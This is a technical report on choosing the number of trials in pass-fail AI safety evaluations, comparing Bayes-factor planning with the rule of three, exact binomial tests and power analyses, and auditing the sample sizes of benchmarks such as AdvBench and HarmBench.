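# Planning the Number of Trials in Pass-Fail AI Safety Evaluations with Bayes Factors

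## What a count of failures can show

A pass-fail safety evaluation runs an AI system many times, grades each run as a pass or a failure, and uses the number of failures to judge whether the system fails too often. A failure might be giving help with a crime when asked, or an AI agent leaking a password during an office task. Runs cost money and take time to grade, so the planner has to choose how many to do. With too few runs, a dangerous system and a safe one can easily produce the same number of failures. Bayes-factor planning is one way to choose the number of runs. The planner writes down which failure rates would be acceptable and which would not, then picks enough runs that the count will probably give strong evidence for one or the other. Most of the method comes from clinical trials and experimental psychology.

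A planner needs several hundred runs to distinguish a system that fails 0.5% of the time (one run in 200) from one that fails 2% of the time (one in 50). One hundred runs are too few. The better system fails exactly once in 100 runs about 30% of the time, and the worse system does so about 27% of the time, so a planner who sees one failure learns almost nothing about which system was tested. Calculating the number of runs needed requires a few definitions.

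### Trials and failure rates

A *trial* is one run of the system, graded pass or fail. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a judge to label each output 0 or 1, and the same prompt can get different labels on different runs because a language model picks its words partly at random. The *failure rate*, $p$, is the probability that a trial with a prompt drawn from a stated set, under a stated procedure and grader, is a failure.

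The qualifiers in that definition matter because a harm rate depends on the scoring rule and the way bad behaviour is elicited, as well as on the model (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). If the judge is erratic, as Kher and colleagues note, the rate describes the whole pipeline, including the judge.

Evaluators also need to state what counts as one run. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so 4 in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The same issue arises when a human attacker sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, and Kaur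 counts that whole campaign as a single trial.

If every trial has the same failure rate and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probability of failure in another, then the number of failures $k$ in $n$ trials follows the *binomial distribution*:

$$P(k \mid n, p) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The first term counts the orders in which $k$ failures and $n-k$ passes can occur, and the rest is the probability of any one such order. The formula requires independent trials, but trials in an evaluation are often dependent. For example, ten rewordings of one jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. For now, we assume that each trial uses a new prompt drawn at random from a large pool.

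### The Bayes factor, one trial at a time

A *hypothesis* here is a claim about the failure rate. The planner has two: "acceptable", which puts the rate at 0.5%, and "unacceptable", which puts it at 2%. Each gives a probability for any count of failures the evaluation might produce. The *likelihood ratio* is a count's probability under "acceptable" divided by its probability under "unacceptable". The *Bayes factor* generalizes this ratio to cover hypotheses that spread probability over a range of rates. *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* (Stefan, Gronau and colleagues, 2019) explains that the two quantities are equal when each hypothesis names one exact rate.

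Authors disagree about which hypothesis to put in the numerator of a Bayes factor. From here on, a Bayes factor above 1 favours "acceptable" and one below 1 favours "unacceptable". *Bayesian Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (Kelter and Pawel, 2025) uses the same convention for binomial counts, with the hypothesis of a low rate in the numerator. Kaur uses the reciprocal, so a value of 0.77 for a clean run in Kaur's notation is a Bayes factor of 1.3 here.

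For the two example rates the binomial term for orderings is the same above and below the line, and it cancels. What remains is

$$\text{BF} = \left(\frac{0.005}{0.02}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.995}{0.98}\right)^{n-k} \approx 0.25^{\,k} \times 1.0153^{\,n-k}$$

The planner can update the Bayes factor after every trial, starting from 1. A pass multiplies it by about 1.015 and a failure by 0.25, so the order of the trials doesn't affect the final value.

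A failure changes the Bayes factor much more than a pass does. The probability of a pass is 98% under "unacceptable" and 99.5% under the other hypothesis, so each pass multiplies the Bayes factor by only about 1.0153. A failure is rare under both hypotheses but four times as likely under "unacceptable", so it divides the Bayes factor by 4. Offsetting one failure therefore takes $\ln 4 / \ln 1.0153$, or about 91, passes.

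A run with one failure can still favor "acceptable". After 199 passes and one failure, the Bayes factor is 5.1 in favor of "acceptable", because a system with a 2% failure rate would be expected to fail about four times in 200 trials. Kaur makes the same point about benchmarks, that a long enough run with only one harmful output supports the safer hypothesis. For this pair of rates, the break-even point is one failure in about 92 trials.

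*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* (Wagenmakers, Marsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that any Bayes factor builds up by multiplication like this, with each step comparing how well the two hypotheses predicted the next observation. The multipliers are constant only when both hypotheses specify an exact rate. When a hypothesis covers a range of rates, its prediction for the next trial changes as results come in, so the multipliers change too.

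The Bayes factor measures what the trials contributed. What someone should believe afterwards also depends on what they believed before, and odds make the combination simple. *Prior odds* are the probability of "acceptable" divided by the probability of "unacceptable" before testing, *posterior odds* are the same ratio after testing, and

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{Bayes factor}$$

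Two hundred trials without a failure give a Bayes factor of about 21. Someone who began at even odds ends at 21 to 1, a probability of about 95% that the system is acceptable. Someone who began at 9 to 1 against, perhaps because the previous version of the system did badly, ends at about 2.3 to 1 in favour, or 70%. Both can accept the same Bayes factor despite their different starting odds, which is the main reason for reporting it separately. Both probabilities depend on the assumption that one of the two rates is the true one.

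### Pass, fail and inconclusive

The planner sets an *evidence threshold* in advance to turn a Bayes factor into a decision. With a threshold of 10, the system passes if the Bayes factor reaches 10 and fails if it drops to 1/10, and the evaluation is inconclusive if the value stays in between. Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, give 3 and 10 as the conventional thresholds for substantial and strong evidence. They treat a value between 1/3 and 3 as an absence of evidence, which means more data are needed.

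Here is what that rule does with 200 trials.

| Failures in 200 trials | Bayes factor | Verdict | Probability if the rate is 0.5% | Probability if the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9 | Pass | 36.7% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 5.1 | Inconclusive | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 1.3 | Inconclusive | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 0.31 | Inconclusive | 6.1% | 19.6% |
| 4 or more | 0.08 or less | Fail | 1.9% | 56.9% |

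Two kinds of error are possible. A *false pass* is passing a system whose rate is unacceptable, which happens here 1.8% of the time when the rate is 2%. Kaur calls a clean result from a harmful system "false certification". A *false alarm* is failing a system whose rate is acceptable, which happens here with probability 1.9%. Kelter and Pawel call this a Bayesian type-I error, after its counterpart in classical statistics.

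Both error rates are low, and yet 200 trials make a poor plan. *Power* is the probability of reaching the correct verdict with the required evidence, and a system with an acceptable rate has only a 37% chance of earning its pass. Most of the time, 61%, it gets no verdict at all. A system at 2% fails as it should 57% of the time. So a planner who looks only at the two errors will miss what is wrong with this design, which is that it so often ends without an answer. (*Bayesian power* averages the same probability over a spread of plausible rates, when the planner does not want to bet on one.)

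### Why a non-significant result is not a pass

Many evaluators would use a significance test instead. It starts from a null hypothesis, such as a failure rate of 0.5%, and computes a *p-value*, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of at least as many failures as the evaluation produced. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is called "significant" and counts as evidence against the null hypothesis.

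Suppose 50 trials produce one failure. The p-value is 0.22, which is not significant, but reporting no evidence of an unacceptable failure rate would be misleading, because one in 50 is exactly the unacceptable rate. The Bayes factor is 0.53, which slightly favours "unacceptable", so the result is inconclusive. When there are no failures, the p-value is 1 however many trials were run, because every possible count is at least zero. The Bayes factor in favour of "acceptable" is 1.2 after ten trials without a failure and 95 after 300.

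The p-value is calculated from the null hypothesis alone, so it does not measure how badly the alternative hypothesis predicted the data. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain this limitation using the distinction between evidence of absence and absence of evidence. A p-value of 0.20 can accompany either a Bayes factor of 15 for the null hypothesis, which is evidence of absence, or a Bayes factor of 1.5, which is absence of evidence.

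The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology illustrates the problem with treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. It repeated published experiments, including 15 effects that it treated as null results. By one of its criteria, a replication succeeded if the original and the repeat were both non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met it. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data with Bayes factors and found only one case in which both studies gave a factor of at least 3 in favour of no effect. Most of the others had too little data to show whether there was an effect. The paper adds that researchers can meet the non-significance criterion almost at will by running a tiny study. A safety evaluation that treats "no significant excess of failures" as a pass has the same flaw, because running fewer trials makes a pass more likely.

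The evaluator can repair the significance test by reversing it, so that the *unacceptable* rate is the null hypothesis. Then 149 trials without a failure give a p-value just under 0.05, which is evidence that the rate is below 2%. Pawel and colleagues describe a two-sided version of this method, called equivalence testing. On the cancer studies it gave 4 successes in 15, only slightly more than the Bayes factors did. However, the reversed test can only support a pass. If the result is non-significant, the evaluator still can't tell whether the system is bad or the evaluation was too small. A Bayes factor can support either a pass or a fail, and a value near 1 means that the data favor neither.

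### Rates that neither hypothesis names

A Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses it is given, and a third may fit the data better than both. Halsey (2025) makes this point about likelihood ratios in general in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. In the running example, a system with a true failure rate of 1% is just below the break-even point of one failure in 92 trials. Its Bayes factor will fluctuate for a long time and then, given enough trials, drift towards "acceptable", even though the system fails at twice the acceptable rate. The strength of the evidence also depends on the rates chosen. Two hundred trials without a failure give a Bayes factor of 21 when "unacceptable" means 2%, but only 2.7 when it means 1%.

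Describing uncertainty about the failure rate requires a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. The usual choice is the *beta distribution*. Its two parameters, $a$ and $b$, behave roughly like counts of failures and passes already seen. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and it concentrates more tightly around that mean as $a$ and $b$ grow. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning every rate is equally plausible. The beta distribution is convenient because updating it takes only addition. If Beta($a$, $b$) describes the uncertainty before testing, then Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$) describes it after $k$ failures in $n$ trials. Kher and colleagues rely on this property, as do Kelter and Pawel.

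With a flat prior, one failure in 200 trials gives a Beta(2, 200) posterior, which has a mean of about 1%. The probability that the failure rate is below 0.5% is then 27%, and the probability that it is above 2% is 9%. The remaining probability, about 65%, is on rates between 0.5% and 2%, which neither of the planner's hypotheses covers.

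## How safety evaluations are sized today

Evaluators rarely use Bayes factors to choose the number of trials. Many run every prompt in an existing benchmark, so the number of trials is the number of prompts in the benchmark. Evaluators who do calculate a number use classical statistics, and the result depends on what they want to show. They need about 300 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time. If they want to show that a new system fails half as often as an old one that fails 1% of the time, they need several thousand trials of each system.

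### Taking the benchmark as it comes

AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, HarmBench has 400, and StrongREJECT has 313. These sizes may be unrelated to the failure rate an evaluator wants to detect. For example, the Chinese subset of SafetyBench that Kaur uses has 2,100 questions because its makers wanted it to suit the content filters and rate limits of commercial AI services. They removed items with highly sensitive keywords and then kept 300 questions in each of seven categories.

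Safety benchmarks also typically run each prompt only once, as Larsen (2026) notes in *The Instability of Safety*, so the number of trials equals the number of prompts. In Larsen's tests of one small model, however, a single run matched the verdict from repeated runs only 92.5% of the time. Evaluators don't use a formula to set the number of trials, and they learn what the result can support only after the test.

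### Bounding one system's failure rate

An evaluator who sees no failures will want to know how high the failure rate could still be. A system with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on studies in which nothing went wrong. A run of AdvBench with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one failure in 174 trials. A run of 2,100 trials with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.14%.

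The same equation gives a sample size when the evaluator fixes the bound in advance:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2% takes 149 trials without a failure. A bound of 1% takes 299, and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would get through all the trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which can't be calculated without a prior.

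If there are failures, the evaluator can use the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which extends the calculation to any count. Its one-sided upper bound after $k$ failures is the rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer has a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p_{\text{upper}}^{\,j}\, (1-p_{\text{upper}})^{n-j} = 0.05$$

The interval is called "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. One failure in 200 trials gives an upper bound of 2.35%. Kaur calculates a two-sided interval from 0.33% to 3.09% for the Claude 2 result of four flagged prompts in 328.

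The zero-failure rule has a serious weakness as a planning method because it makes no allowance for a good system having an unlucky run. Bounding the failure rate below 2%, for example, requires 149 trials without a failure. A system that fails 0.5% of the time has a 53% chance of failing at least once in 149 trials, and a single failure raises the upper bound to 3.1%. The plan would therefore fail to certify this system more often than not, even though its failure rate is acceptable.

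### The exact binomial test with a power target

The remedy is to allow a few failures and run more trials. The evaluator uses the reversed significance test, with the unacceptable rate $p_0$ as the null hypothesis, and passes the system if it fails at most $c$ times. The plan has to satisfy two conditions, where $X$ is the number of failures and $p_1$ is the acceptable rate:

$$P(X \le c \mid n, p_0) \le 0.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X \le c \mid n, p_1) \ge 0.80$$

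The condition on the left limits false passes, and the one on the right sets the power. For each $n$, the evaluator finds the largest $c$ that keeps the chance of a false pass at or below 5%, then chooses the smallest $n$ with enough power. The calculation below uses 2% as the unacceptable rate and 0.5% as the acceptable one.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a 0.5% system passes | Bayes factor if it only just passes |
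|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 47% | 9.6 |
| 236 | 1 | 67% | 8.9 |
| 313 | 2 | 79% | 7.0 |
| 386 | 3 | 87% | 5.3 |

The smallest plan with 80% power has 386 trials. A plan with 313 trials falls short of that target by less than a percentage point, but adding trials lowers its power at first. The plan allows only two failures until it reaches 386 trials, so each extra trial before then gives a good system another chance to exceed the limit. Power falls to 70% at 385 trials, then jumps to 87% at 386, when the limit rises. An evaluator who rounds up the number of trials as a precaution should recalculate the power.

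The last column shows how this test differs from a Bayes-factor rule. Every row is a borderline pass with a p-value just under 0.05, yet the Bayes factor in favor of the acceptable rate decreases down the table and never reaches 10. Three failures in 386 trials are unlikely if the failure rate is 2%, but they are also somewhat more than the roughly two expected at 0.5%, which the significance test does not take into account.

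In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the exact test to dangerous capabilities. They call a trial a "success" when the model does the dangerous thing, which is a failure in the terms used here. They argue that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't do it at a rate that matters for policy. They derive the test and its power curves, apply them to published data, and find that several widely cited evaluations reported a capability absent after too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied. They also give a version that checks the results as they arrive, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

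Their paper also covers evaluations that test many capabilities at once. If an evaluator runs ten tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass can be far above 5%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests is then allowed a 0.5% chance of a false pass, and bounding a rate below 2% takes 263 clean trials instead of 149. The correction matters when the evaluator reports each capability separately. A developer who releases a model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need it, because a model with one dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability.

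If a test's method is too weak to draw out a capability, running more trials with that method won't reveal it. This is one reason to take seriously the judgement in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that current tests generally can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the last one. The standard tools for this come from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic at a time when most published benchmark scores had no error bars. The starting point is the *standard error*, a measure of how much an observed rate $\hat p$ would vary if someone repeated the evaluation with new questions:

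$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of $\hat p$. This works well for a model that gets 65% of 5,000 questions right, but it is inaccurate when failures are rare. With no failures, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. With one failure in 200 trials, the interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, while the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval reaches 2.8%.

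To plan a comparison, Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ between models A and B that answer the same questions:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The two $z$ values come from the bell curve and are 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false positive and 0.84 for 80% power. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the models varies from question to question. Each $\sigma^2$ measures how much one model's score varies when it answers the same question again, and $K$ is the number of answers the evaluator collects per question. In Miller's example, with no run-to-run variation and $\omega^2 = 1/9$, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. In another example, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest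 detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Safety comparisons are harder because the differences are so small in absolute terms. Halving a 1% failure rate is a change of half a percentage point, and the formula divides by the square of that number. When the evaluator tests the two systems on separate sets of prompts, once per prompt, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

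Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts for each system in a one-sided 5% test, the figure that Kaur reports. A two-sided 5% test takes 4,670.

Miller recommends giving both models the same questions, because models tend to do badly on the same ones and this shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are compared. For rare failures, this could greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. In the most favourable case, where the new system fails only on prompts that the old one also fails, the number drops to about 1,230. If the two systems' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts gives almost no reduction.

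When no formula fits the design, evaluators can estimate power by *Monte Carlo simulation*. They assume a true failure rate for each system, simulate thousands of pairs of results, apply the planned test to each pair, and record how often it detects the difference. They then increase the number of trials until the estimated power is high enough. The estimate has a small random error, which shrinks with more draws.

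Simulation is most useful when the planner has to divide a budget between more prompts and more answers per prompt. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) extends an earlier simulator, which produced only p-values, to estimate power and examine that trade-off. The published version, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026), concludes that for many common metrics, even five to ten responses per item from each model and each team of human raters are too few for reliable significance tests.

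### Kaur's audit of eight suites

Kaur's July 2026 paper uses these tools to check whether existing safety suites are big enough. For each of eight suites, Kaur assumed a failure rate for an older model and half that rate for a newer one. Kaur then simulated 8,000 pairs of failure counts from the binomial distribution at each setting and applied a one-sided 5% test to each pair. The main setting was a failure rate of 1%, which Kaur treats as typical of a frontier model. Kaur also used rates of 8%, 2.5% and 0.3%.

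Kaur also calculated the probability that a harmful system passes every trial (false certification) at several harm rates. The table shows four of the suites. The power figures are Kaur's, and the other two columns follow from $(1-p)^n$.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Chance of a clean run at a 1% rate | Chance of a clean run at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
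| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | below 0.1% | 12.2% |

At a 1% failure rate, no suite reaches 80% power for the comparison between two models. A developer who halves the failure rate and checks with AdvBench will miss the improvement about three times in four. AdvBench is still large enough to show that a single model's failure rate on similar prompts is below 1%. To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, the model must pass all of at least 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have that many.

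These results depend on the assumed failure rate. At 8%, four of the eight suites have adequate power even for the comparison. At 0.1%, none can keep false certification below 5%, and failures much rarer than that need a different approach.

Kaur acknowledges that the audit relies on limited data. The only fact it uses about each suite is the number of prompts. Kaur took the failure rates from the few published estimates and applied the same rates to every suite, although XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The calculations also treat every prompt as independent, which probably makes the suites look more informative than they are. The results are best read as an assessment of the suites' sample sizes, not a ranking of their quality.

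### Laboratory and official practice

Developers' safety reports often lead with comparisons to earlier models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic summarises the safeguards results by saying that the model performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8. Its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes running a "standard set of safety evaluations", with mixed results relative to Claude Mythos 5. Reusing one set makes it easier to track changes between releases, but it also fixes the number of prompts before anyone asks what difference the evaluation should detect. A report that calls two models comparable should give the sample size, because with a few hundred prompts a model that fails twice as often can easily look comparable.

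Older reports often omitted that information. In a preliminary review of nine documents that developers published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one harm result reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents described how strongly results from related prompts were correlated.

Official guidance now recommends planning the sample size. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends running several trials per item and, "where possible", using power analysis to choose the number of items, but it gives no power target or formula. It mostly concerns capability tests and leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards and tests of how likely a model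 is to misbehave, which make up much of pass-fail safety evaluation.

The Network suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the final run, as a starting point, so that evaluators don't tune their prompts on the same items they report. For a 520-prompt benchmark, that leaves 104 to 156 prompts and raises the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures from 0.57% to between 1.9% and 2.8%. The Network adds that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentage. A planner should therefore work out the size of the final set first and find the tuning prompts elsewhere.

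In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A month later it published a technical report, summarised in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. This matters for planning because accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain. Running more trials per question makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only a sample of the possible questions. The report uses generalized linear mixed models to separate variation between questions from variation within them, and demonstrates the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

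The UK AI Security Institute uses a Bayesian version of the same idea. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models results in layers, with repeated runs grouped within questions and questions within subject areas, so that each layer informs the estimates for the others. The researchers designed it partly for evaluations of AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and there may be fewer than 20 results to analyse. It produces a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the model and the prior. They argue that this is better than checking a single score against a threshold, since with a threshold of 25%, a model that scores 24.9% is hardly safer than one that scores 25.1%.

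One of the decision rules Luettgau and colleagues use treats two models as equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is risky because running very few trials on one model widens its interval, which makes a finding of equivalence more likely. Treating a non-significant result as a pass has the same problem.

HiBayES is for analysing results that the evaluator already has, and its documentation says to use it after exploring the data. According to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, another ICML 2026 paper, methods of this kind "remain largely absent from AI evaluation practice".

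### The closest existing rule to a Bayes factor

None of this guidance uses a Bayes factor to set the number of trials. Miller's formula and the exact test of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use significance and power. HiBayES is Bayesian, but it compares statistical models by estimating how well they would predict new data.

Kaur comes closest. Alongside the 299-prompt rule, the paper gives a sample size based on the likelihood ratio, which is the Bayes factor for two exact rates. In the notation used here, with $p_s$ as the acceptable rate, $p_u$ as the unacceptable one and an evidence threshold of 10, a clean run needs

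$$n = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln\left[(1-p_s)/(1-p_u)\right]}$$

For failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, this gives 458 trials. The rule has the same weakness as the rule of three, because it requires a run with no failures, which even a good system will seldom produce. A system that fails 0.5% of the time passes all 458 trials only about 10% of the time, and a single failure cuts the Bayes factor from 10 to 5.

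## Choosing the rates, the evidence threshold and the priors

Before calculating the number of trials, the planner has to choose the failure rates to tell apart, the Bayes factor needed for a verdict, and the prior distributions over failure rates. The priors need the most care. For example, if failure rates below 1% count as acceptable, nine trials without a failure give a Bayes factor above 10 in favour of "acceptable" under a common default prior.

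### One cut-off or two rates

A regulator would naturally state a limit as a single cut-off, such as a maximum acceptable failure rate of 1%. This has the advantage of giving every system a correct verdict. But systems just above the cut-off are hard to distinguish from acceptable ones, because a system that fails 1.1% of the time produces almost the same results as one that fails 1% of the time.

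To see how bad this gets, compare an acceptable rate $p_s$ with a system whose true rate is $p_u$. Each trial adds, on average, this much to the logarithm of the evidence for "unacceptable":

$$D = p_u \ln\frac{p_u}{p_s} + (1-p_u)\ln\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}$$

Dividing $\ln 10$ by $D$ gives the number of trials after which the evidence averages a factor of 10. The results below use a $p_s$ of 1%.

| True failure rate | Trials before the evidence averages 10 |
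|---|---|
| 4% | about 90 |
| 2% | about 590 |
| 1.5% | about 2,100 |
| 1.1% | about 47,000 |

When the two rates are close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the planner guessed the true rate exactly and because roughly half of all evaluations of that size would produce less evidence than the average.

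The usual remedy is to choose two rates with a gap between them, such as 0.5% and 2% in the running example. Kelter and Pawel discuss this choice for a lung cancer trial. The standard treatment helped about 20% of patients, and the researchers hoped a new combination would help 40%. Some trials of this kind test "at most 20%" against "more than 40%" and ignore everything in between. Kelter and Pawel call that somewhat unrealistic, since a drug could easily help 30% of patients, and they test "at most 20%" against "more than 20%" instead.

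They also offer a compromise, which is to keep the single cut-off at 20% in the hypotheses but, in one version of the plan, size the trial for a drug that helps about 40% of patients. A safety planner could likewise keep a 1% cut-off and size the evaluation for systems that fail 0.25% or 4% of the time. A system that fails 1.1% of the time will then usually get an inconclusive result, which is reasonable because nobody should release or reject a system over a tenth of a percentage point.

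The unacceptable rate should be based on the harm that failures would do. An operator whose AI agent handles 10,000 office tasks a day would see about 200 leaked passwords a day at a 2% failure rate and about 50 at 0.5%, if the test tasks resemble the real ones. The acceptable rate should be one that a good system can reach, because otherwise systems will rarely pass the evaluation.

The number of trials required depends heavily on the ratio between the acceptable and unacceptable failure rates. Suppose that the unacceptable rate is 1% and the planner wants a Bayes factor of 10 from a run with no failures. By Kaur's formula, the run needs 2,281 trials if the acceptable rate is 0.9% and 306 if it is 0.25%. Lowering the acceptable rate further makes little difference, because even a rate of zero requires 230 trials.

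Both rates also depend on the grader, so a planner who switches to a stricter judge has to set them again.

### How much evidence to demand

The person who decides whether to release a system can mistakenly release an unacceptable one (a false pass) or hold back an acceptable one (a false alarm). How much evidence to demand depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let $L$ be the loss from a false pass divided by the loss from a false alarm. If $L$ is 100, a false pass is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

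Measured in false alarms, passing the system has an expected cost of $L \times P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \text{data})$. Holding it back has an expected cost of $P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{data})$. Passing is the cheaper choice when the posterior odds on "acceptable" are at least $L$. Because the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, the rule is to pass the system when

$$\text{BF} \ge \frac{L}{\text{prior odds on "acceptable"}}$$

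Kaur derives the same rule but uses the reciprocal of the threshold, $\tau = 1/(L \cdot O_0)$, where $O_0$ is the prior odds on "unacceptable". A $\tau$ of 1/100 corresponds to a threshold of 100 in this report.

The table applies the rule to the running example.

| Cost ratio $L$ | Prior odds on "acceptable" | Evidence threshold | Trials needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 10 | 152 |
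| 100 | 9 to 1 | 11 | 159 |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 100 | 304 |
| 100 | 1 to 9 | 900 | 448 |

The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. Raising the threshold from 10 to 900 roughly triples the length of a clean run, and doubling $L$ adds about 46 trials, so the planner needs only a rough value for the cost ratio. The failure rates affect the number of trials much more. In Kaur's example, a regulator with even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100 needs 915 clean trials when the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that. The same regulator needs 92,097 when the unacceptable rate is 0.01%.

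People find it hard to put a number on $L$ directly. Wilson, Wason and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions*, describe a way to find it by asking about gambles. To adapt this to safety evaluations, suppose a decision-maker is evaluating two systems and can either accept one false alarm for certain or take a gamble that causes both a false alarm and a false pass with probability $q$ and no error otherwise. If the two options seem equally bad when $q$ is 1%, then $L = (1-q)/q = 99$. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking more of these questions than the calculation needs, because the extra answers reveal inconsistencies. They also suggest calculating the error probabilities that different costs would lead to and letting decision-makers who can't agree choose among those.

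At even prior odds, the conventional thresholds of 3 and 10 correspond to treating a false pass as 3 or 10 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio of 10 may be right for a chatbot that is sometimes rude, but it seems far too low for one that might help someone make a weapon. The verbal labels for Bayes factors don't settle the choice of threshold either, because different scales disagree. Pawel and Held count 10 as the start of strong evidence, whereas the table in *A Bayesian Discrete Framework for Enhancing Decision-Making Processes in Clinical Trial Designs* (2026) labels everything from 3 to 20 "substantial". Wong and Tendeiro (2025), in *On a generalizable approach for sample size determination in Bayesian t tests*, call such labels "somewhat arbitrary". They advise researchers to set a threshold for each problem before collecting data and to report the exact Bayes factor.

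A low threshold can still make sense for an early screening test. In Kelter and Pawel's lung cancer example, the trial needs 110 patients for a 90% chance of strong evidence that a working drug works, and 245 for the same chance of strong evidence that a useless drug is useless. With a threshold of 3, the numbers fall to 61 and 60. They consider the lower threshold justified because the trial only decides whether to keep studying the drug. A developer choosing which of several draft models to evaluate fully is in a similar position, but a release decision has no later trial to catch a mistake.

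If the prior odds on "acceptable" are 200 to 1 and $L$ is 100, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.5, so the system would pass without any testing. This may be the right decision for someone who really has such odds, but a developer who is merely confident could use the rule to skip the evaluation. A planner can prevent this by requiring a Bayes factor of at least 10, even when the rule gives a lower threshold.

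The rule also sets only the threshold for a pass. The system stays unreleased whether the Bayes factor is 5 or 1/50, but at 5 it is sensible to run more trials, while at 1/50 the developer should fix the system. The second threshold, such as 1/10, separates these cases, and its value depends on how much further trials cost compared with unnecessary repairs. Wilson and colleagues handle a similar choice between stopping, proceeding after changes, and proceeding by assigning a loss to each kind of mistake and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss.

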